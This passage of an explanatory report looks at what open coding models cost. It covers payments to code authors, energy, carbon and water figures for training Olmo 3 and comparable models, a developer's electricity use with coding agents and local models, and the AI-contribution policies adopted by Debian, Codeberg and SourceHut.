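Sending the money would cost more than that. The top of Kandpal and Raffel's range is a thousand times the training cost. At that level, the maintainer would get about $410, and Ai2 would have to pay $2.75 billion. The $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors, about $3,000 a book, would come to less than $7 each if it were divided among the 224 million repositories in The Stack v3.

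Dividing the money by tokens would also reward long-winded code and encourage people to fill GitHub with generated files. It ignores how useful each piece of code was to the model, which is hard to measure. A maker could instead give the whole $189,500 to the thousand most widely used projects, at about $190 each, or to a fund that pays for security work on shared software. Either would do more good than millions of tiny transfers, but most of the people who wrote the code would still get nothing.

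Many programmers would not want the money anyway, and being paid 41 cents may not make someone who objects to language models feel any better about them.

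## What did training open models cost the environment?

For most open models, nobody outside the maker can say how training affected the environment. Olmo 3 is the best-documented exception. Ai2 used about 12.3 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity to develop it, roughly what 1,200 American homes use in a year. Most of that electricity went to experiments rather than to the models Ai2 released.

### How the accounting works

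Estimates start from GPU-hours. A GPU is the kind of processor that trains language models, and a GPU-hour is one of them running for an hour. The rest is multiplication:

- electricity = GPU-hours × average power per GPU × overhead
- emissions = electricity × carbon intensity of the supply
- water = electricity × litres consumed per kilowatt-hour

Overhead covers the network, the cooling and the rest of the server. Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas released per kilowatt-hour, expressed as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming (CO2 equivalent). The water figure includes the water that the data centre evaporates for cooling and the water that power stations consume.

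*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) applies this method to Olmo 3. Pretraining the larger model took 1.05 million GPU-hours at about 649 watts per GPU. The paper adds 74% for the other equipment and then 20% for the building, which brings the electricity to 1.42 GWh. The local utility, Austin Energy, reports 0.332 kg of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour, so the run emitted about 472 tonnes. It also consumed 1.8 million litres of water, at 1.29 litres per kilowatt-hour.

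Manufacturing the hardware also produces emissions. Nvidia does not publish these for its GPUs, so Morrison and colleagues use an older estimate and spread it over a four-year working life, which comes to 13 grams of CO2 equivalent per GPU-hour. They call this a rough approximation.

Reported emissions from electricity also depend on the accounting method. A location-based figure uses the average carbon intensity of the grid where the machines are, while a market-based figure uses that of the electricity the company has contracted to buy. If a data centre uses 1 GWh on a grid that emits 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, its location-based emissions are 400 tonnes. If it buys certificates for 1 GWh from a wind farm elsewhere, its market-based emissions are zero, although the same power stations are supplying it. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 reports 11,390 tonnes location-based and zero market-based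 for the whole family.

The market-based figure is informative if the contract got the wind farm built, but not if the farm would have sold the same power anyway. *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI*, by the French climate consultancy Carbone 4, argues that current accounting rules for "green" electricity do little to speed up decarbonisation. The location-based figure is safer for comparing models.

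### Olmo 3, with the experiments included

Ai2 measured the power use of its GPUs in Texas more than once a second. Morrison and colleagues calculated everything else, using an outside estimate of server overhead and the operator's figure for the building's efficiency. They also counted 4.9 million GPU-hours of synthetic data generation on Frontier, a US government supercomputer in Tennessee. Their emissions figure for that work is less certain because it matches the carbon intensity of electricity in Austin, not Tennessee.

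The total is about 4,251 tonnes of CO2 equivalent and 15,887 kilolitres of water. Final training runs account for 647 tonnes of the emissions, development for 2,757, synthetic data for 675 and hardware manufacture for 172. Counting only the final runs would miss about 85% of the emissions.

Development compute, meaning the experiments, failed runs and comparisons, made up 82.2% of the GPU-hours, leaving out the synthetic data, whose processors are not comparable. The share varies by stage:

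| Stage | Total GPU-hours | Final runs | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,452 | 1,284,762 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,054 | 62,183 | 97.5% |
| Imitating worked examples | 299,635 | 21,293 | 92.9% |
| Learning from ranked answers | 67,269 | 1,947 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,412,630 | 115,142 | 91.8% |
| **All stages** | **8,335,040** | **1,485,329** | **82.2%** |

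Pretraining had the smallest share of computing spent outside the final runs, because those runs are so long. In mid-training, the team switched to a smaller and richer mix of data. The final runs were short, and choosing the mix took about 40 times as much computing as those runs did.

Training a model to reason also used more energy. After the stages that the two versions share, post-training the 32-billion-parameter Think model took 17 times as much energy as post-training the Instruct model, which answers without long reasoning. Generating attempts for reinforcement learning accounted for 87% of Think's post-training energy, because the attempts averaged over 10,000 tokens. The GPUs that updated the model using those attempts were idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for more attempts. Even so, Think's extra post-training used only about 0.1 GWh, compared with 1.42 GWh for pretraining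 the 32-billion-parameter model.

Generating electricity consumed all the operational water, because the Texas data centre circulates its cooling water in a closed loop. Morrison and colleagues conclude that water use depends mainly on how operators cool their buildings and where they get their power. At a given site, though, a larger experiment still consumes more water.

### Did the share of experiments really rise from 50%?

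*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, covers the first OLMo models and their immediate successors, up to 13 billion parameters. It estimates that creating these models emitted 493 tonnes of CO2 equivalent and used 2.769 million litres of water. It also reports that development had about 50% of the impact of training.

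That figure has a different denominator from the 82.2%. Development emitted 159 tonnes and the final runs 312, so development emissions were about half those of final training, but a third of the total. The 82.2% is measured in GPU-hours, and by that measure development took 680,000 of 1.65 million, or 41%. The 2026 study gives the earlier result as about 50% of total compute, and so reports an increase of roughly 65%. With the same denominator for both, the share doubled from 41% to 82.2%.

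The reported totals, on the other hand, overstate the growth in emissions. The 2026 total is more than eight times the 2025 one, but the earlier study counted only the power used by the GPUs and the building's overhead, not the rest of the server. If the same 74% is added to its electricity, its total rises from 493 tonnes to about 840, and the increase is about fivefold. Some of that increase comes from synthetic data generation, which the earlier total did not include.

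### Other models with published figures

The Swiss Apertus models have published energy estimates, and two French projects have published life-cycle assessments, which include the manufacture of hardware.

Moshi, a speech model from the Paris laboratory Kyutai, does not write code, but Kyutai shared its internal logs, so the account of its experiments is unusually complete. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) found that training the final versions took less than 4% of the project's computing, while debugging and failed runs took almost 14%.

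The other is Mistral Large 2, an open-weight model with 123 billion parameters. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives its footprint "after 18 months of usage", so the total seems to combine training with use. *French AI startup discloses full lifecycle consumption and emissions*, a news report on the study, lists data centre construction and users' equipment among the items counted.

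| Model | Electricity | CO2 equivalent | Water | What the figures include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 12.3 GWh | 4,251 t | 15.9 million litres | Final runs, development, synthetic data, hardware |
| Earlier OLMo models | 1.4 GWh | 493 t | 2.8 million litres | Final runs, development, hardware; electricity omits non-GPU server parts |
| Moshi | 5 GWh | 319 t | 19 million litres | Final runs, development, hardware (except its water); no data preparation |
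| Apertus 1.0 | About 5 GWh | No figure | No figure | Pretraining only, at an assumed power |
| Apertus 1.5 | About 5 GWh | No figure | No figure | Whole project except idle time, at an assumed power |
| Mistral Large 2 | No figure | 20,400 t | 281 million litres | Training, 18 months of use, hardware |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No figure | 420 t | No figure | Final training only, assuming full GPU power |

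The Llama figures come from Meta, as reported in the 2025 OLMo study. The study found no public figures for the environmental impact of training Qwen 2.5, the family from which Alibaba built QwQ. Olmo 3's account is therefore incomplete too, because Ai2 counted the electricity it used to generate synthetic data but not the electricity Alibaba used to train the models that generated some of that data.

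Training Moshi used about 40% as much electricity as training Olmo 3 but emitted less than a tenth as much carbon, largely because Moshi was trained in France, which relies heavily on nuclear power. Moshi still consumed more water. López-Rauhut and colleagues note that nuclear and hydroelectric power are among the most water-intensive sources, while Poland's coal-heavy grid emits a lot of carbon but uses little water. Moving training to a lower-carbon grid may therefore increase water use, which is a serious problem where water is scarce.

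Apertus was trained in Switzerland on hydropower, so its paper, *Apertus*, describes the computing centre as almost carbon neutral. Water from Lake Lugano cools the machines and returns to the lake. The paper's claim that no water is consumed covers only this cooling, because hydropower reservoirs also lose water by evaporation. Clean electricity is also limited, and Carbone 4 expects growing competition for it, so a supercomputer that uses hydropower may leave other users with dirtier electricity.

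### Why the most open makers can look worst

Comparing the total emissions reported for Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1 8B is badly misleading because the totals cover different work. Meta's 420 tonnes cover the final training of one model, whereas Ai2's total of 4,251 tonnes, ten times as much, covers two model sizes, several versions and every experiment behind them. The final runs for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models emitted about 109 tonnes, roughly a quarter of Meta's figure for a model of similar size. But Meta trained on more text, about 15 trillion tokens against 6 trillion, and assumed that its GPUs always ran at full power, so this comparison doesn't show which company trains models with lower emissions either.

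At closed companies, too, most of the environmental impact of developing models probably comes from work other than final training runs. Morrison and colleagues cite an Epoch AI analysis of financial disclosures, in which final runs accounted for only 10% to 23% of research computing budgets at three major AI companies. The analysis measures dollars rather than energy, but Olmo 3's final runs fall within the same range, at 17.8% of GPU-hours.

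The final run's share also depends on what counts as part of the project. López-Rauhut and colleagues think this share is so low for Moshi partly because Kyutai was new, so the logs cover nearly everything it had to learn. An established laboratory starts with lessons from earlier projects, whose electricity use is recorded elsewhere or not at all. Moshi was also an unusual model. The final run took 15.5% of the computing for its more conventional text component, close to the share for Olmo 3.

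Openness can also increase a model's actual environmental footprint. Researchers who publish a method often retrain a model with one part changed, to show what that part contributes. These tests, together with safety analyses, took 11% of the computing used for Moshi, about three times as much as training the final models. A company that publishes only weights can skip many of these tests. But published results may save other teams from repeating the same experiments, and no footprint study includes that saving.

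A model with no published figure should be judged more harshly than one with a large figure. A comparison is fair only if the figures cover the same things, and a developer who picks the model with the lowest published figure will often be choosing the one whose maker left the most out of its count.

### Efficiency gains and the rebound effect

*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) estimates the impacts of training 234 notable AI systems released between 2013 and 2025. It finds that energy use, carbon emissions and depletion of metals all grew exponentially, even though training methods improved and GPUs now do far more calculation per unit of electricity than they did ten years ago.

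They attribute this to a rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes an activity cheaper, so people do more of it and the expected saving shrinks or disappears. When a GPU does twice as much work for the same electricity, a laboratory can halve its electricity bill or train a model that needs twice as much computation. Laboratories have mostly increased computation by at least as much as efficiency improved, and the models trained on the most efficient hardware tended to use the most energy.

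Morand and colleagues simulated a 25% fall in the carbon intensity of electricity every year since 2019, and training emissions still rose. More efficient chips also tend to have a higher manufacturing footprint, and frequent upgrades shift some of the harm from power stations to mines and factories. Manufacture accounts for about 20% of their estimate for GPT-4, compared with 4% of the total for Olmo 3. If the share were also 20% for Olmo 3, its total would be about 5,100 tonnes.

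The estimates for single models can be far off. For BLOOM, the BigScience project's 176-billion-parameter model, the method gives 220 tonnes, while published estimates range from 50 to 80, because it used the wrong location and electricity supply. Errors of that size hardly matter to a trend that spans several orders of magnitude. A more important limitation is that the database favours systems that advanced the field, which tend to be large, so it provides little evidence about ordinary models.

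A rebound effect is also harder to show than growth, because investors put huge sums into AI over this period and laboratories might have trained bigger models even if chips had not improved. Morand and colleagues say only that their results are consistent with a rebound. They do establish that efficiency gains have not been enough to reduce the total, so a maker who advertises a more efficient method has not yet shown that it has reduced energy use.

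### Does reusing open weights save energy?

Open weights could reduce the total environmental impact by sparing other teams from pretraining their own models. Kyutai trained its own text model as a starting point for Moshi, and the training and experiments for that model took 14% of the project's computing. Kyutai might have avoided much of this by starting from a model someone else had released.

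Building on an existing model can save energy in training, but the rest of the project can use up the saving. Apertus's developers made version 1.5 by continuing to train the 1.0 models, adding images and audio, instead of starting again. Xu and colleagues estimate that the logged production runs used 1.1 GWh, compared with roughly 5 GWh for pretraining version 1.0. The 5 GWh figure assumes 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. The main 1.0 run logged about 6 million GPU-hours, or 3.4 GWh at the same assumed power, though that count leaves out failures and downtime. By either figure, the production runs for 1.5 used far less energy, but the whole 1.5 project used about 5 GWh once experiments, post-training and evaluation were included, as much as the high estimate for pretraining 1.0.

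Whether reuse saves energy overall depends on what the teams would otherwise have done. If training from scratch takes 5 GWh and continuing from existing weights takes 1.1 GWh, excluding experiments, a team that would have trained from scratch saves 3.9 GWh, while a team that would have trained nothing adds 1.1 GWh. Reuse then lowers total energy use only if more than 22% of the teams would otherwise have trained from scratch. With the lower figure of 3.4 GWh for training from scratch, the threshold is about 32%. Few organisations can afford to pretrain a large model, so at this scale the share could easily fall below the threshold.

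The threshold is much lower for lighter adaptation. The final post-training specific to Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter Instruct model used 5,659 kilowatt-hours, while the final runs for its base model used 1.51 million. Avoiding one such base model would save enough energy for nearly 270 of these adaptations, although each would also involve its own experiments.

A fully open release can also save other teams some of the experiments, because it includes the recipe and the data. But teams sometimes redo part of the work. The Apertus team took 245,898 prompts from a dataset that Ai2 had published with Olmo 3, discarded the original answers, and had 24 other models write new ones.

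## How much does a developer's own use add, and does running a model locally change it?

A developer who works with a coding agent for much of the day probably uses between one and three kilowatt-hours (kWh) of data centre electricity a day, about as much as one or two refrigerators. A small open model on a laptop uses less, partly because it completes less work. A large open model on a private server usually needs more electricity than the same model on a busy shared server.

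### Why an agent uses more than a chatbot

Google put the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant at 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman gave about 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query. A coding agent, by contrast, can call the model several times to handle one request. When a developer asks for a bug fix, the model first outputs a request to see a file. Software on the developer's laptop sends the file back, and the model then outputs another request, for a second file or a test run. Each call includes the whole conversation so far.

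In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) looked at Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Instructions and tool descriptions took up about 22,000 tokens before Couch typed anything, and a single message could trigger five or ten calls.

Providers save computation by caching the results of processing each token so that later calls can reuse them. Reusing stored context takes much less energy than processing it again, but it still takes some, because the model uses all of that context for each new token it generates.

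*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code. Cached context made up 94.8% of the 993 million tokens, and the model read about 260 cached tokens for every token it wrote. The context grew 5.3-fold over a session but only 1.4-fold within a task, which means that much of what the agent reread was left over from earlier tasks. The team estimated that starting each task in a fresh session would have cut energy use by about 60%. The real saving would be smaller, since the agent would sometimes have to look things up again.

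### Two developers who measured themselves

Claude Code logs every call on the user's machine, so developers can count their tokens exactly. Estimating how much electricity those tokens used takes guesswork, because Anthropic publishes no energy figure per token or per prompt.

Couch started from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a query to GPT-4o with 100,000 tokens of context takes 40 Wh. Couch divided this among kinds of token in proportion to Anthropic's prices, which are five times as high for output as for new input, and a tenth as high for cached input as for new input. This gives 1,950 Wh per million tokens for output, 390 for new input and 39 for cached input. Couch's median session had 24 calls and 592,000 tokens, which comes to 41 Wh. On a median day, with two or three agents running at once for a few hours, the total was 1,300 Wh.

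Couch calls the assumption that energy follows price "pretty silly", since prices also reflect business strategy. A rough check suggests that the result is the right order of magnitude. If each dollar of Anthropic's revenue, then about $10 billion a year, involved as much energy as a dollar of Couch's use, running its models would take about 85 megawatts. A researcher at Epoch AI put the real figure at more than 80 megawatts.

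The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather did a similar exercise in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (August 2026). Over eight weeks, 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 calls and used 3.2 billion tokens, 96% of them cached. Using three published conversion methods, including Couch's, Hausfather estimated the energy use at 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330, or about 3 kWh a day. If those weeks were typical, a year's use would emit about 370 kg of CO2 equivalent on average American electricity, or half of one passenger's emissions on a return flight between San Francisco and New York.

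The two differ mainly in how much they used the agent. Hausfather's median session took about 600 Wh, 15 times as much as Couch's, but it also used about 17 times as many tokens, partly because Hausfather ran large data analyses. Their daily totals, 3 kWh for Hausfather and 1.3 kWh for Couch, are closer, presumably because Couch ran more and shorter sessions. Hausfather's total is also a mean, which a few heavy days pull up (the heaviest took 11 kWh), while Couch's is a median.

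Their similar figures per token are weak confirmation, because both assume that a cached token takes a tenth of the energy of a new one. Vartziotis and colleagues show how much this matters. For their engineer's ten weeks, they got about 10 kWh with EcoLogits, an estimator that ignores input tokens, and about 250 kWh with their own method, which includes the energy of rereading. At the higher rate per token, Hausfather's eight weeks would come to roughly 800 kWh, well outside the stated range. But the team calibrated its method on much shorter requests, and places its result towards the high end of what is plausible.

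A lower token count also doesn't always mean lower energy use. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) measured three agent systems for software engineering, and the one that used the fewest tokens used the most energy.

Anthropic also does not disclose where its data centres are or what supplies their power, so emissions are even less certain than electricity use. Hunner, in *On the enviromental impact of using LLMs for writing code*, assumes that data centres use electricity 48% more carbon-intensive than the American average, and estimates that Couch's median day produces about 715 grams of CO2. Hausfather's figure for the average grid would give about 440 grams. Google has published more than Anthropic, but Couch complains that it reports 0.24 Wh for the median prompt without disclosing how long that prompt is.

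### A small model on a laptop

Anyone can measure an open model's electricity use directly. *AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) measured a coding agent running on an Apple M1 Max laptop with a compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B. On the 500 real GitHub issues in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, the average attempt took about eight minutes and used about 2.7 Wh.

The agent resolved 94 of the 500 issues. Failed attempts used twice as much energy as successful ones, 3.0 Wh against 1.5, because the agent ran for longer. All 500 attempts together used about 1,358 Wh, or 14.4 Wh for each issue resolved, and failed attempts used 90% of that electricity. A developer would still have to deal with the other 406 issues, perhaps by sending them to a larger model.

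Pham and colleagues trained a small program to recognise failing attempts early and stop them. It could cut wasted energy by 15 to 20% while losing fewer than 5% of successful attempts.

Newer small models are much better than this one. If one of them resolved 60% of the issues with the same energy per attempt, each success would take 4.5 Wh. But newer models often reason at length before they act. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested 86 models and found that turning reasoning on multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised scores across seven benchmarks by a median of 4.5 points. If the newer model needed reasoning to reach 60%, each success would take about 17 Wh, which is more than with the old model.

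The power a laptop can draw limits its total energy use. At a steady 60 watts for eight hours, it would use 0.48 kWh, just over a third of Couch's median day. The same limit also makes the laptop slow. At eight minutes per issue, Pham's laptop would attempt about 58 issues in a working day and resolve 11.

The choice of model can matter more than where it runs. In *Green Code or Costly Code?*, Emami, Weigell and colleagues (2026) ran 11 open models on their own server with two GPUs. Each model wrote solutions to 1,000 programming problems, then revised them five times to make them faster. The last column of the table shows each model's energy use divided by the number of problems it solved.

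| Model | Energy for 1,000 problems | Solved | Energy per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 242 Wh | 51.3% | 0.47 Wh |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 643 Wh | 78.6% | 0.82 Wh |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,785 Wh | 81.0% | 2.20 Wh |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 952 Wh | 25.0% | 3.81 Wh |

The number of parameters is an unreliable guide to a model's energy use. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has more parameters than Qwen3.5-27B but needed about a third of the energy. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token (about 3 billion of 35 billion). *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) found a 6.4-fold difference in energy between two 7-billion-parameter models.

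A developer's settings also affect how much energy a model uses. Solovyeva and Castor (2026), in *Towards Green AI*, found that three of ten small models kept generating text after finishing the requested function. Stopping them at that point saved between 44% and 89% of the energy without making the code less accurate. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Evaluating the Environmental Impact of using SLMs and Prompt Engineering*, tried generating five solutions to each exercise and picking the most consistent one. This used 4.9 times as much energy as generating one, but raised the success rate only from 63.9% to 65.8%. Very small models may be useless for some tasks. The 3-billion-parameter StarCoder2 answered one of the exercises with a row of zeros.

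Generated code also uses electricity whenever it runs. In 38 of the 44 setups that Emami and colleagues tested, the revised code took more energy to run than a human solution to the same problem. But the human solutions were top-rated on a programming forum, so an ordinary developer's code might not have used less energy than the models' code.

### A private server or a shared one

The largest open models do not fit on a laptop. A developer can run one on a private server or send requests to a company that runs it for many customers.

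The company's main advantage is batching. A GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory to write a token. It can then use them to write the next token for many requests at once, which raises its output much more than its power use. *Understanding Efficiency* (2026) finds that the energy per output token falls rapidly as the batch grows. A developer working alone rarely has enough requests waiting to fill a batch.

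Agents may benefit less from batching than chatbots do. Requests in a batch can share the model's weights, but each needs memory for its own context, so an agent's long context leaves less room for other requests. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, compared handling 16 requests together with handling one at a time. Batching cut the energy per token by a factor of 6.3 when contexts were 512 tokens long, but only by a factor of 1.17 at about 4,000 tokens. Each request produced just ten tokens, so most of the energy probably went into reading the prompt, which an agent with cached context largely avoids. Batching could therefore reduce an agent's energy per token by a good deal more than a factor of 1.17.

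Private servers also use electricity while idle. Alizadeh, Saurabh and Castor (2026), in *Green AI*, measured an idle Nvidia A100 GPU at 47 watts. Twenty idle hours would use 0.94 kWh, over 70% of what Couch's agents use on a median day. A large model may need eight GPUs, which would use 7.5 kWh over the same period, not counting the rest of the server. A developer can avoid most of this by switching the server off, but then has to wait for the model to load again.

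Shared services also have idle hardware, but it is spread across many customers. Yang and Armour cite Google's finding that serving models uses about 1.7 times as much energy in total as the active AI processors alone. The extra energy goes to idle capacity, the other parts of the computers and the building.

Leitch (2026), in *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, estimates that turning text into cause-and-effect diagrams takes 1.6 Wh per query in a shared data centre and between 5.9 and 10.3 Wh on a Mac Studio, a powerful desktop computer. This is not a coding task, and the figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. Leitch did not meter the power, and compared closed models in the data centre with open ones on the Mac.

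Leitch also compares the Mac with a private server that has two H100 GPUs, assuming that each machine is busy 30% of the time. The published results are 19 Wh per query for the Mac and 37 Wh for the server, but Leitch's own power figures give about 8 and 16 Wh. Either way, the server uses about twice as much energy per query. This may overstate the difference, because Leitch assumes that the server draws 2,500 watts when idle, which seems high for two GPUs.

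Desktop hardware can be efficient when it is kept busy. When Yang and Armour ran the same models on several fully busy machines, the processor in Nvidia's small GB10 desktop computer used 53% to 62% as much energy as a workstation graphics card, and the GH200, a server chip, used 61% to 77% as much. The LWN commenter who said that a data centre would do the same work with less power is probably right about a single developer, but mainly because data centres keep their hardware busy. A team that shares one server and runs long jobs overnight could achieve much of the same saving.

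### Where the electricity comes from

A less efficient machine can cause lower emissions if it runs on cleaner electricity. Al Mamun and Uddin ran the same coding exercises on a machine in Alberta, where most electricity comes from fossil fuels, and on a less efficient one in Ontario, which relies on nuclear and hydroelectric power. The Ontario machine used 114% more energy per exercise but emitted 78% less CO2.

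Vartziotis and colleagues give carbon intensities of 384 grams per kWh for the United States, 35 for Sweden and 589 for Poland. A task that takes 1 kWh on a shared server on the average American grid would therefore emit 384 grams. If a developer's own machine needed five times as much electricity, the same task would emit 175 grams in Sweden and nearly 3 kg in Poland.

These figures are averages over all the electricity a grid supplies. When somebody switches on another machine, the grid has to produce a little more, and the extra may come from a gas plant even where most electricity is clean. Vartziotis and colleagues say that the emissions from this extra production, called marginal emissions, are a better basis for decisions, but that using them requires knowing where and when the model runs. Somebody running a model at home knows this, but customers of a closed service generally don't.

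### Dividing up the energy of training

The energy used to train a model can be divided by the number of its users or by the number of tokens they process. If 10,000 people use Olmo 3, each user's share of the 12.3 GWh used to train it is 1,230 kWh, more than Hausfather's agents use in a year. If a million people use it, each share is 12.3 kWh, or about what Hausfather's agents use in four days. The share per million tokens would be 123 Wh if users processed 100 trillion tokens in all, and 12.3 Wh if they processed 1,000 trillion.

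Each share depends heavily on how much training energy is counted and how many users it is divided among. Counting only the final training runs, which Morrison and colleagues put at 1.95 GWh, would make every share about a sixth as large. Nobody knows how many people use an open model, because anyone can copy it and run it offline. It is also unclear whether to count people who use other models built from Olmo 3.

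A bigger problem is that popularity makes each user's figure look better while total energy use rises. Suppose that every user also needs 50 kWh to run the model:

| Users | Training share | Running the model | Total per user | Total for all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,230 kWh | 50 kWh | 1,280 kWh | 12.8 GWh |
| 1,000,000 | 12.3 kWh | 50 kWh | 62.3 kWh | 62.3 GWh |

The figure per user falls by 95%, although nobody has become more efficient, and the total rises almost fivefold. A company could truthfully advertise the lower figure per user without mentioning the higher total.

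### What one more user adds

The training share is only an average. Suppose Olmo 3 has 10,000 users and one more developer downloads it. The newcomer's training share is about 1,229.9 kWh and everyone else's falls by about 0.12 kWh, but Ai2's electricity use for training doesn't change.

The marginal figure is the energy that an extra user adds. For a finished model, this includes almost no training energy, unless use of the model prompts its maker to train a successor. The extra user does add the electricity for running the model, which depends on how many tokens they use, how often the model fails and how busy the hardware is.

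A developer deciding whether to use Olmo 3 tomorrow should therefore look at the marginal figure. Going by the training share would mean avoiding any model that few people use yet, even if it takes less energy to run than a popular one. However, the marginal figure does not help judge whether Ai2's training was worth the electricity. If all 10,000 users counted only what they added, no one's total would include the 12.3 GWh.

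## How have free software projects answered the question?

Free software projects have mostly faced the narrower question of whether to accept code written using AI models. Most projects with a policy accept it on conditions. Some refuse it partly because of how companies train models, but hardly any project treats open models differently from closed ones, and the clearest exception is more favourable to closed models.

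*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1,000 of the most popular repositories on GitHub and found AI policies for contributors in 118 of them. Of these, 78% allow AI-assisted contributions and 22% discourage or forbid them. About half require contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 74% require a person to oversee the work.

### Debian's vote of August 2026

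Debian's developers produced the fullest record of the arguments. Their withdrawn 2025 proposal was about which models Debian could distribute. In August 2026 they voted on whether people could use models to contribute to Debian. They chose among eight proposals, most of which included detailed reasons.

Matthias Geiger proposed writing a ban into the Social Contract, Debian's statement of its basic commitments. Geiger's reasons included unclear copyright, unreliable output, the strain on reviewers and the conduct of AI companies. Their crawlers had ignored licences and robots.txt and made parts of Debian's infrastructure unreachable, and training used a "staggering amount of resources". Geiger conceded that a single session with a model does little direct harm, but argued that people can use models only because companies behaved this way.

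Ian Jackson wanted Debian to reject models as far as practical, citing environmental damage, the exploitation of authors and many other harms. Jackson thought a complete ban impractical because much of Debian's software comes from projects that accept AI-written code. Jackson instead proposed asking contributors to avoid models and requiring them to write all messages to other people themselves.

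Holger Levsen called climate damage a "deal-breaker". Levsen objected to who trains the models, how they do it and what this does to limited resources, but not to the technology itself ("just maths"). Levsen answered the common reply that other activities are worse for the climate by saying that this is a reason to make up for them. But the proposal was only a statement of position that encouraged contributors to avoid models where practical.

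Gard Spreemann proposed that only humans should create contributions, although contributors could still use a model for research or analysis. Spreemann was concerned that people who submit generated material leave others to do the extra checking.

The remaining four proposals allowed AI-written contributions. Lucas Nussbaum's proposal set conditions, including disclosure and a check on the licence of any copied material. Pierre-Elliott Bécue's did not endorse the tools but described a ban as unenforceable. Tobias Frost's encouraged contributors to avoid AI where practical but left the decision to them. Marc Haber's, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", neither endorsed nor prohibited them. Haber argued that the tools can save volunteers' time and that contributors should meet the same standards whatever tools they use. His text discusses copyright and confidentiality but does not mention the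 environment, data workers or crawlers.

Voters ranked the options, and the winner was the one that a majority preferred in each head-to-head comparison. To stay in the running, an option also had to beat "none of the above", by a simple majority for most proposals and by three to one for the ban. Debian published these results, with the votes for each proposal first:

| Proposal | Against "none of the above" | Against the winner |
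|---|---|---|
| Ban (Geiger) | 144–257 | 115–287 |
| Allow with conditions (Nussbaum) | 267–139 | 148–203 |
| Reject as far as practical (Jackson) | 176–230 | 127–272 |
| Accept for Debian's own work (Bécue) | 259–146 | 115–232 |
| **Responsible use (Haber)** | 281–126 | Winner |
| Caution (Frost) | 276–133 | 130–210 |
| Created by humans (Spreemann) | 213–192 | 139–251 |
| Climate damage is decisive (Levsen) | 225–176 | 154–244 |

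The ban would have failed even without the three-to-one rule. The climate statement did much better, since most voters with a preference wanted Debian to adopt it rather than nothing. At least 81 people (225 minus 144) preferred the climate statement, but not the ban, to "none of the above". At least 71 (225 minus 154) preferred the climate statement to "none of the above" but ranked Haber's text at least as high as the climate statement.

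Many of Debian's developers seem to share the concern about the climate and still want to permit AI. These positions can be consistent. Levsen's text also left the decision to contributors, so someone could agree with all of it and still not want a rule. Others may have thought that helping overworked volunteers mattered more, or that Debian's decision would hardly affect the climate. The ballots do not record anyone's reasons, and some people may have found the climate statement tolerable enough to rank above "none of the above" without agreeing with it.

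### Codeberg and SourceHut

Codeberg's members passed two motions in July 2026. One declared that Codeberg would not use its users' code or data to train generative AI. The other, to stop hosting projects written mainly by AI, passed by 358 votes to 144, with 14 abstentions. About half of the active members voted.

Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues blame AI for higher hardware prices as well as the load from crawlers. A type of drive that cost Codeberg €700 a few years ago now costs €3,700. They also cite pollution and rising electricity and water bills near data centres, and complain that people can use models to regenerate copyleft code without its sharing conditions. Their other main reasons concern how people use AI. Some projects with one developer and almost no users take up as much storage and testing capacity as Codeberg's largest community projects, and maintainers increasingly suspect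 each other of passing off generated work as their own.

These last problems would be the same with an open model. A project written with Olmo 3 takes up as much space on Codeberg's servers as the same project written with Claude.

Codeberg's new rule is less strict in practice than it sounds. Codeberg does not plan to scan for AI-written code or delete large numbers of projects at once. Projects with an active community or a long history before language models are unlikely to be affected, and Codeberg will probably tolerate small experiments. Projects that agents build on their own or that depend heavily on models are the most likely to have to leave.

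In *Codeberg Divides*, Ronacher (2026) accepts that Codeberg may run its site as it likes, but wants a host to be predictable and reasonably neutral towards the open-source software on it. Ronacher thinks a democratic host without a clear constitution can be worse at this than a corporation.

SourceHut (2026), another host for free software projects, announced a stricter rule in August. From 10 September, new projects could not contain original material written with generative AI, or software that facilitates its use. SourceHut's staff call the climate their biggest concern. They also object that AI companies ignore software licences and pay people in poor countries the minimum wage for work in inhumane conditions. Their policy is one of the few to mention labour, data and environmental costs together.

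SourceHut's staff also complain that the models are proprietary and give little back to open source. This is fair to say of Claude, but not of Olmo 3. The rule makes no exception for models like Olmo 3, although the staff will consider exceptions case by case. As written, the rule would even exclude a program for running an open model on a laptop. SourceHut discourages developers from asking a model questions or having it review their work privately, but does not prohibit either.

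### Servo, GCC and Rust

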